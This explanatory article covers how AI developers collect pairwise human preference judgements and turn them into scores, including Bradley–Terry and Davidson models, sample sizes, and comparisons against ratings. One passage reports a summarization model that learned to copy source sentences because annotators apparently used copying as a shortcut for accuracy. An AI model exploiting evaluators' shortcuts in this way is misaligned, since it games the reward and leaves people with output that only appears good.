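# Pairwise comparison of model outputs as a way to collect human preference data

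## What a pairwise comparison is and who is asked to make it

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two things is better. Developers of AI models collect these judgements on the text, code and pictures their models produce by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking them to pick one. They use the choices to train models and to decide which version of a model to release. Many of the people who choose are paid, but some developers also ask users of their chatbots and image generators to choose.

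In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two responses, or model answers, to the same prompt, which is what someone asks the model, and chooses between them. In one example, the prompt was "What are some interesting flavorings i can mix with my beef patties?" One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, then digressed to say that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". Asked which response was more helpful, one person chose the second. The pair comes from a collection that the AI company Anthropic built for training. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed it to people they had recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. People who judge responses for pay or by arrangement are called annotators, to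 distinguish them from users, who come to the model for an answer.

Each comparison is stored as a short record of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, sometimes with a reason. Such records are preference data. Some records hold more detail. One in *HelpSteer 3*, a free collection of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains a request for a JavaScript program that scrambles a line of text, two candidate programs, and ratings from three annotators on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The annotators gave −1, −3 and −2, each with a sentence or so of explanation, and the overall score is −2.

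Training uses little of that detail. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a script that prepares the collection for use, labels the first response "chosen" and the second "rejected" if the overall score is below zero, and discards the size of the score. If the score is zero, the script enters the first response as both chosen and rejected and logs a warning.

A developer can use such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. The reward model can score far more responses than any team could read, and the developer then trains the main model to produce responses that score well. (Some methods skip this step and train the main model on the pairs directly.)

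The source of the responses people compare matters because a reward model fitted to one model's responses may misjudge another's. Preference data are on-policy when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* notes that the term is stricter in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and on-policy data come only from its newest version. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran into this problem when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. Their program for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. The evidence for text is more mixed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people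 preferred a summarizer trained on fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one trained only on the original model's output, but fresh data made no real difference for continuing a passage in a given style.

### Why ask for a choice

The method is based on the premise that it is easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. Most readers could pick a favourite within a minute, but many could not write either poem.

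Judging an answer is also easier than writing a formula for what makes it good. Reinforcement learning ordinarily needs such a formula, called a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Demonstration may not help either, since a person cannot easily show a machine how to move a body unlike a human one, but people can recognise the result when they see it. The same researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

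The argument is much weaker where a formula does exist. A program can check the answer to a sum or run the tests on a piece of code, and developers now train models directly on such checks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the paper on NVIDIA's collection of comparisons, that human preferences still matter for tasks such as writing an engaging story, because a program can't easily verify creativity, pace and plot.

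The premise concerns only effort, and a judgement that comes easily may also be shallow. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize articles, and it became what they describe as a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Annotators preferred its summaries to ones written by people. Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspect that some of them checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The model may therefore have learned to satisfy this shortcut as well as the annotators' preferences about summaries.

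Some comparisons still require expertise, even if the premise holds. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have work experience in software engineering to compare code, and a relevant degree to compare answers to science questions. People with those qualifications could probably have written many of the answers themselves. Comparing answers instead saves these experts time, but a layperson cannot replace them.

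### What a choice leaves open

A pairwise choice shows only that the chosen response is better than the other, and both may be wrong. In the JavaScript record, for example, the request was to reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters in each word, and then insert "the first letter of each word" between each pair of letters. For the word "cat", the natural reading gives "tcacc". The preferred program prints "ttatc" because it inserts the first letter of the reversed word. The rejected program skips the insertion and prints "tac". One annotator who reviewed the preferred program called its choice of letter a mistake, while another thought the request was ambiguous and the code fully correct. The pair used for training labels the preferred program "chosen" and includes none of this information.

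Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a pair of wrong answers, since one may be less wrong than the other. But designers of comparisons differ on whether annotators may refuse to choose. Wang and colleagues offered the option "Neither response is valid" and discarded every comparison in which at least one annotator picked it. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* describes a 2026 audit with one label for ties and another for pairs in which both responses are bad or which are impossible to judge. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators had to prefer one of two research reports, with no third option.

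An annotator can confidently prefer an answer for reasons other than its correctness. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a study in which annotators comparing answers to coding questions were explicitly told to disregard correctness and judge which answer better suited a described person. This design was sensible for the study's purpose, but someone who later found only the stored choices could easily mistake them for judgments about whether the code was correct.

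### Three settings

Who answers the question, and what that person gets in return, varies a good deal.

In the best-documented setting, paid annotators produce training data. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on the comparisons that Wang and colleagues published, with three to five people judging each pair. Developers pay for this work, and Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data supplier at about $500,000. Annotators' wages can be modest. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, each about 350 words long including the prompt. The developer gets the data, and later users get a better model if their tastes resemble the annotators'. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their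 annotators and researchers, and not to human values in some broader sense.

Staff or hired testers also make comparisons to decide between versions of a model. Under the instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), each evaluator receives three files, one for each pairing of three model versions, and makes 150 judgements per file. The responses are labelled only A and B, and the labels switch at random from row to row so that evaluators can't learn to favour a version. The results are usually summarised as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to another's. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that annotators preferred their largest new model to GPT-3, its predecessor of the same size, 85% of the time. The employer again pays for the evaluators' time, and users benefit without doing anything if the better version is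 released. Comparisons made for testing can also be used for training, as when Ziegler and colleagues added theirs to the training data after testing.

The third group is users of a live product. Lambert describes receiving two answers from different test versions of ChatGPT that were very close in content. The user wanted one answer and is given two to read, without pay. The company gets a judgement from the person who asked the question, whereas hired annotators usually judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Future users may also benefit, but the user who makes the choice benefits only if the second answer is worth having.

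The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for every request, and users pick one as part of getting the picture they want. People can also look at four images far faster than they can read two essays. According to Lambert, image-generation companies train their models on these selections.

Arena, a public website, fits none of these settings neatly. Its visitors prompt two models and vote on the responses, so they are users in a sense, but the site's purpose is to compare models. Lambert reports that in 2026 its annualized revenue was about $100 million, about eight months after it began selling evaluations to companies.

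### Origins

The method is much older than AI. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He noticed that an observer who compares the same pair on different occasions doesn't always choose the same specimen, and he used how often the observer prefers one to estimate how far apart the two are on a scale of excellence. They are close together if the observer prefers one 55% of the time, and far apart if the figure is 99%.

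The version of pairwise comparison that AI developers use today came out of food research. Bradley (1982) recounts in *Paired Comparisons* that he and his colleague Milton Terry arrived at its formula in 1952 while working on taste tests, where people judge more easily with few samples at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula for chess in 1929. In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven. Pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which looks like near indifference even though the two judges had opposite tastes.

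Food researchers also noticed that different purposes call for different judges. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, recommended three to ten good judges for detecting small differences between products. Panels for consumer preference should instead be large, untrained and representative of the market, and their tests should be simple.

Christiano and colleagues brought the method to modern deep learning in 2017. Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better behaviour. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers left the pairs that annotators could not compare out of the database. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours of work, or $36 at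 the US minimum wage.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text instead of clips. They asked annotators to pick the best of four texts rather than the better of two, to get more use out of each prompt the annotators had read. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were applying the approach to general requests from OpenAI's customers, and 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' responses. People preferred the output of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

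Christiano's contractors took a few seconds to make each choice, but later comparisons can take much longer. In those that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, the average conversation is about 2,600 characters long and each response about 1,700. The conversation and two responses total roughly a thousand words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

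## How choices are turned into scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the formula that Bradley and Terry arrived at in their work on taste tests. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number, its strength, and assumes that people choose between two items in proportion to their strengths. If A has strength p and B has strength q, then

P(A chosen over B) = p / (p + q)

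If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, people choose A three times out of four. The odds on A are p/q, the number of times people choose A for each time they choose B. Here, the odds are 3 to 1.

It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. This logarithm is the item's score. If A's score is a and B's is b, then p = e^a and q = e^b. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^a, which gives

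P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of a − b, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. When A's score is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 3, they choose A 95% of the time.

Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons and B to C in 70%. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 70/30 = 2.33. The formula makes odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C are 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, and A should beat C in 3.5/4.5, or about 78%, of comparisons. A's score is 0.41 above B's and B's is 0.85 above C's, which puts A's about 1.25 above C's. Nobody has to compare A with C to get this figure, so a developer can rank dozens of models from a fraction of the possible pairs. But the 78% is a prediction, and if people who compare A with C choose A only 55% of the time,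 the formula does not fit these three items.

### Fitting the scores

Because real choices do not match the formula exactly, analysts look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. They multiply together the probabilities that the formula gives to each observed choice, and adjust the scores until the product is as large as possible.

The pork tasting from Bradley and Terry's work is small enough to fit by hand. The two judges together compared each pair of diets ten times, and the first, second and third diets won 8, 12 and 10 times. When every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores make each diet's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If the third diet's score is set at 0, the first diet gets −0.27 and the second 0.27. The second diet then has a 63% chance of winning against the first and a 57% chance against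 the third, so its expected total over ten comparisons with each is 12 wins.

The method fails if one item wins every comparison, because raising that item's score always makes the data more probable, so no finite score is best. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition for finite scores, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other.

A reward model uses the same formula but gets its scores differently. Most responses in a training collection appear in only one comparison, so a response's own record of wins is of little use. Instead, a neural network computes the score from the text. Developers typically build one by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. If the network gives the chosen response a score of c and the rejected response a score of r, the loss for that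 pair, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(r − c))

Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of all the choices. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Pairs that the network gets wrong therefore change it much more than pairs it already gets right. For undecided pairs in *HelpSteer 3*, NVIDIA's script enters the same response as both chosen and rejected. The score difference is then always zero and the loss is always 0.69, so the network learns nothing from these pairs.

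### Scores have no zero point

Adding 100 to every score changes neither the differences between scores nor the predicted choices, so comparisons can determine only the gaps between scores. For a pair of responses scored 5 and 4, the predicted chance that the higher-scored response is preferred is 73%, the same as for a pair scored −20 and −21. Both responses in either pair could be excellent, or both could be useless.

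In a reward model, the arbitrary constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. This follows from the setup analysed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). People compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't directly show whether an answer to a medical question is better than a poem. The model still scores both, but the difference between the scores may mean little.

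A comparison score alone does not show whether an answer is good enough. That takes an outside reference, such as a set of answers whose quality people have judged separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 150 Chinese paintings that experts had both compared in pairs and rated from 1 to 5. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors to place the comparison scores on the five-point scale. They computed the scores by two methods. The results differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them.

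### One scale for every quality

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that a single number determines preferences and that it doesn't matter who is choosing. It warns that real data often violate these assumptions. The single number has to reflect many factors, and in a lecture Lambert mentions helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface.

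A single score can combine several qualities without harm if people weigh them the same way in every comparison, but they may not. Suppose answer A is short and somewhat inaccurate, B is longer and slightly more accurate, and C is longest and fully accurate. A reader who likes brevity and overlooks small differences in accuracy will prefer A to B and B to C. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is too large to overlook, so the reader prefers C to A. No scores can represent these choices, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

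*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for such cycles: different attributes dominate different comparisons. As a remedy, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes modelling general quality, which puts responses in a fixed order, separately from matters such as style and brevity, where preferences can form cycles.

The formula can also go wrong without a cycle. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) constructs a case in which people prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time each, and B to C about 88% of the time. A wins both of its contests, but if people compare each pair 100 times, B collects 128 wins to A's 120 because it beats C so often, and the fitted scores put B first. Xing attributes this to some differences being easier to notice than others. B's advantage over C might be obvious at a glance, while A's advantage over both takes careful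 reading to find.

### People who can be pooled

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example from voting theory. A third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

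If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal and the formula predicts an even split for each pair, even though people prefer one output in each pair by two to one. The result is worse if the developer collects only comparisons of A with B and of B with C. The scores then fit the collected data perfectly but predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when C actually wins 67% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that when choices don't obey the formula, training finds the closest approximation that does, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

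How much cycles matter in practice is less clear. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair only if the majority's preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that, when at least three people rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. But the theorem requires only one cycle, which would do little damage if it occurred among many nearly equal responses. In their simulation with only three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produced cycles.

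Xing looked for cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. If the formula holds, the odds around any loop of comparisons must multiply to 1, so their logarithms must add up to zero. In the voting example, the odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Xing used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models and left out ties. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds didn't fit any set of scores, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, which suggests that ranking models by one score each loses little. But these votes average over many people and prompts, so they can't show how often the answers to a single prompt form a cycle.

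Pooling can also hide disagreement without creating a cycle, as it did with the two pork judges' opposite tastes. If half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

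### Independent choices

The usual form of maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, which assumes that the choices are independent. Choices made by the same person may not be, since someone who likes long answers will probably favour them every time. The same person often makes many choices in a study. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, describes a study with 821 usable judgements from 87 participants, or about nine each.

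The standard correction in survey statistics is to divide the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices each person makes and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 821 judgements equivalent to only about 445 independent ones. Developers who ignore this will often get reasonable scores but will be too confident in them. Cattelan's review of models for paired comparisons covers versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for such dependence.

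### Ties

The original formula leaves no room for "about the same". Analysts often discard ties or count each one as half a win for both sides. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that it is more natural to give ties a probability of their own. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a way to do this in 1970. In the notation of *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), with p and q again as the strengths,

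P(A wins) = p / (p + q + ν√(pq))

P(tie) = ν√(pq) / (p + q + ν√(pq))

The number ν sets how common ties are, and analysts can estimate it along with the scores. If ν is 0, the formula reduces to the original one. If ν is 1, two equally strong items tie a third of the time.

If A and C from the earlier example have strengths of 3.5 and 1, and ν is 1, then A wins 55% of comparisons, C wins 16%, and 29% are ties. Among the comparisons that aren't ties, the odds on A are still 3.5 to 1, because Davidson designed the formula to preserve them. Counting each tie as half a win for each item would instead give A 70% of the total, or odds of only 2.3 to 1, making the two items look closer than they do under Davidson's formula.

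Ties can also be useful for training. Under Davidson's formula, a tie pulls two scores together, while a win pushes them apart. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested this with a method that trains the main model directly on pairs. Adding near-ties to the training data as clear wins reduced performance on translation and summarization, but labelling them as ties and using a formula that allowed for ties did not. For translation, the researchers identified near-ties with an automatic measure of quality, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with ties that people declare.

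Ties may have little to do with how close two models are in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of the results were ties. Davidson's formula implies that ties are most common between equally strong models, but they found almost no such pattern. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as rated by a language model. Ignoring ties when updating the models' scores improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%.

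A strong and a weak chatbot will both name the capital of France correctly, so a tie on that question is poor evidence that they are equally good in general. The problem is smaller for a reward model because it scores individual responses, and two responses to the same prompt may be equally good. They may also be equally bad, and Davidson's formula treats both cases the same.

### How many comparisons it takes

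A small preference takes many comparisons to detect. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people really prefer a new model to the old one, or whether the true win rate is 50%. The usual test accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and aims for an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists (the power). If the true win rate is w, the number of independent comparisons needed is approximately

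n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)²

For win rates near 50%, the number of comparisons needed is about 2 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. The table also gives the reading time, assuming about four minutes per comparison, which is the estimate for the conversations and responses in Wang and colleagues' collection.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Reading time |
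|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 1,300 hours |
| 52% | 4,900 | 330 hours |
| 55% | 780 | 52 hours |
| 60% | 190 | 13 hours |

These numbers are minimums. If a third of comparisons end in ties and the developer discards them, getting 4,900 decisive choices takes about 7,350 comparisons. The developer needs still more if the same people make repeated choices.

Information theory also helps explain why the numbers are so large. A choice between two options carries one bit of information if both are equally likely, as in a fair coin toss, and less otherwise. A choice that goes one way 78% of the time carries about 0.76 bits. Very little of that information may bear on what the developer wants to know. If the true win rate is 52%, each choice provides on average only about a thousandth of a bit of evidence that the rate is not 50%.

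Xing points out that an even split can mean either that two answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way people failed to notice, such as by avoiding a subtle error. If nobody notices the error, the choices are as random as coin tosses, and collecting more of them won't reveal which answer is better. If people notice it only faintly, the number of choices needed grows with the inverse square of their attention, so halving their attention roughly quadruples that number.

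A graded answer can carry more than one bit of information. The seven-step scale in NVIDIA's records allows up to 2.8 bits per judgement, but the script that keeps only the direction of the preference discards most of the information beyond the first bit.

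## Comparing, ranking and rating as ways to ask

How much a developer can learn from a judgement depends partly on what the annotator was asked. Annotators can pick the better response, declare a tie, say how much better one response is, rank several responses, or score each one. These formats require different amounts of reading, and each loses different information.

### Five formats for the same answers

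In the earlier question about beef patties, answer A has the marinade and answer B digresses about mayonnaise. A reader might find A a little more useful but think neither answer is very good.

In a forced choice, the reader sees two responses and must pick one, which keeps the task simple. But a reader who thinks A is slightly better leaves the same record as one who thinks A is excellent and B useless. A reader who finds no difference must also pick, and the stored data won't show that the choice was arbitrary.

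A choice with a tie adds the option "about the same". Our reader might still pick A, or might decide that the difference is too small to matter. People vary in how readily they call a tie. Among the experts who compared Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, some never declared a tie and others did so in up to 26% of comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left the option out to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. Ties still arose when the researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result. Because the annotators disagreed, 22% of pairs came out at zero, and the researchers dropped those pairs from training.

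Graded strength means asking how much better the preferred response is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and our reader would choose "A slightly better". Lambert describes an eight-step scale from Anthropic's early work that has no middle option. A graded answer doesn't show whether either response is good, and people may mean different things by "slightly" and "much".

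The extra detail adds little time once someone has read both responses. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who judged pairs of long answers to difficult questions about a document. A plain choice took about 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. Choosing a strength of preference is much less work than marking passages and giving reasons.

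In a ranking, the reader puts three or more responses in order. If C lists some herbs and D gives a recipe with garlic and blue cheese, the reader might rank the four responses D, A, C, B. The order doesn't show how much the reader prefers D to A, and the reader has to keep all four responses in mind.

A 1–5 rating concerns a single response. Our reader might give A a 3 and B a 2, which records that neither is very good. No comparison can do that. But the reader might equally give both a 3, and then the small preference for A disappears. Raters also need an idea of what a 3 is, and they have to keep it steady from one response to the next. (The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many products are a rating with two steps.)

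| Format | Possible record | Responses to read | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice with a tie | A, or a tie | 2 | 1.6 bits |
| Five-step strength | A slightly better | 2 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four | D, A, C, B | 4 | 4.6 bits |
| 1–5 rating | A gets 3 | 1 | 2.3 bits |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is an upper limit on the information an answer can carry. Ratings look best by this measure, because someone who reads two responses and rates both can supply up to 4.6 bits, against one bit for a forced choice. But people who answered at random would reach the same limits, so the limits matter less than how much of the answer reflects the responses.

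### What a ranking contains

Four responses can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. It also shows which response is preferred in each of the six possible pairs. Choosing between the responses in each pair separately could carry six bits, since the six choices can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Only 24 of these combinations are consistent with a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

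A ranking cannot contain cycles. If the reader puts D above A and A above C, D is automatically above C, so that pair adds no information. Rankings may therefore make people look more consistent than they are. Someone whose preferences form a cycle has to break it somewhere to produce a ranking, and the data won't record where.

The six pairs are therefore not independent, and an analyst who treats them as if they were will be too confident in the scores. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to break a ranking into pairs. An analyst can keep all six pairs and allow for their dependence, or keep only pairs that share no response, such as D against C and A against B. The second option gives independent pairs under a common model of rankings, but only two from a ranking of four.

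That model, called Plackett–Luce, extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items. It assumes that the reader picks a favourite from all four responses with probabilities proportional to their strengths, then picks a favourite from the remaining three, and so on. If the strengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking the responses from strongest to weakest is

4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 13%

If all orders were equally likely, the chance would be 4%. An analyst can fit this formula to whole rankings without breaking them into pairs.

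The dependence also affects training. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. When the researchers shuffled the resulting pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

Developers accept this complication because rankings take less time to read for. At the average lengths in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, a conversation and four responses take about six minutes to read. Comparing the same responses in six separate pairs would take about 24 minutes, because each annotator would have to read the conversation again.

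The saving has a limit, because people find it harder to choose among many options. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite a recommendation to show no more than seven. They also analysed the simpler task of picking the best of several items, which Ziegler and colleagues used with four texts. Shah and colleagues proved that, in this task, showing more items at once changes the error in the scores only by a constant factor. Their analysis doesn't determine the best number to show, which depends on how quickly people's judgement worsens as options are added.

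### Turning ratings into comparisons

A developer can infer comparisons from ratings without asking for them directly. If a reader gives response A a 3 and response B a 2, the developer can record that A is better. Lambert describes a method of this kind that pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Information theory seems to imply that developers should always ask for ratings and compute comparisons from them when needed. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information, so comparisons computed from ratings contain no more information than the ratings themselves.

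The argument assumes that people compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs. In one task, workers either estimated how much of a box a circle filled or said which of two circles filled more of its box. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The table gives the figures they published in 2015, some of which differ from those of 2014.

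| Task | Error, compared directly | Error, converted from numbers | Time comparing | Time giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
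| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct order, so for those tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed. Direct comparison did better in six of the seven tasks, but the gap is large only for circles and piano notes. The 2014 paper had reported a much larger gap for distances, with 46% errors in the converted numbers. Ratings did slightly better for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing.

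Comparing was also faster in every task, partly because workers gave one answer per pair instead of a number for each item. This advantage would shrink for long responses, where reading takes up most of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues later tested whether the two kinds of comparison could have come from the same process, using 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted ones from six of the tasks. If workers had compared by scoring and subtracting, a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.3% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the test treats answers as independent and each worker gave several. Even so, this is good evidence that the formats are not interchangeable, though it doesn't show which one is better. Bansal and colleagues, whom Zhao and colleagues cite, found that even the same annotators' ratings and rankings disagree on a substantial share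 of items.

### Noise per judgement

To work out when comparisons are better than ratings, Shah and colleagues assume that every item has a true quality. A rating is that quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two items' qualities plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and reports only which item seems better.

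Suppose people make n judgements about d items, spread evenly. Each item then gets n/d ratings, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error of

σ_c² × d/n

The researchers prove that, with enough judgements, the worst-case error from comparisons is σ² × d/n times a factor that depends on the noise and the spread of qualities, but not on n or d. Doubling the number of judgements halves the error for both formats. A developer who has chosen the worse format can get more accurate scores by collecting more data, but the same increase in data would have reduced the other format's error by the same proportion.

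For two nearly equal responses, a choice is more informative than a pair of ratings only if direct comparison makes the typical error at least a fifth smaller than scoring and subtracting would. Rating both responses gives an estimate of the difference with a variance (the square of the typical error) of 2σ_c², where σ_c is the typical error of one rating. A choice reveals only the direction of the perceived difference, which by a standard result in statistics carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the full measurement. If the perceived difference has variance σ², one choice is therefore worth a measurement with variance 1.57σ². If people compare by scoring and subtracting, σ² equals 2σ_c², so the variance is 3.14σ_c² for the choice and 2σ_c² for the ratings. Both methods involve reading the same two responses, and the number of pairs doesn't affect the result. Real ratings would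 do a little worse than this because a five-step scale also discards detail.

The general theorem locates the threshold less precisely. The 2014 version gives a lower and an upper limit for the error from comparisons, but if qualities run from −1 to 1 and σ is 1, the upper limit is more than 500 million times the lower one. Shah and colleagues advise developers to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise. That is practical for city distances but much harder for essays, where nobody knows the right answer.

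Shah and colleagues also compared the final estimates from random groups of five workers. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from numbers. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 and 0.350. They point out that the two formats were also most similar in noise for spelling. But in the revised table, the noise differs by three percentage points for distances and two for spelling, which hardly explains why comparisons roughly halved the error in one task and did not reduce it in the other. Another possible reason is that a single wild guess about a distance can distort an average, whereas in a comparison it counts as one wrong answer.

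### Experts who did both

Each worker on Mechanical Turk either compared or gave numbers, but Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each of three categories: flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. After two days' rest, the expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed. In total, the experts made 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

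The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured the experts' agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 when they compared and 0.62 when they rated. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

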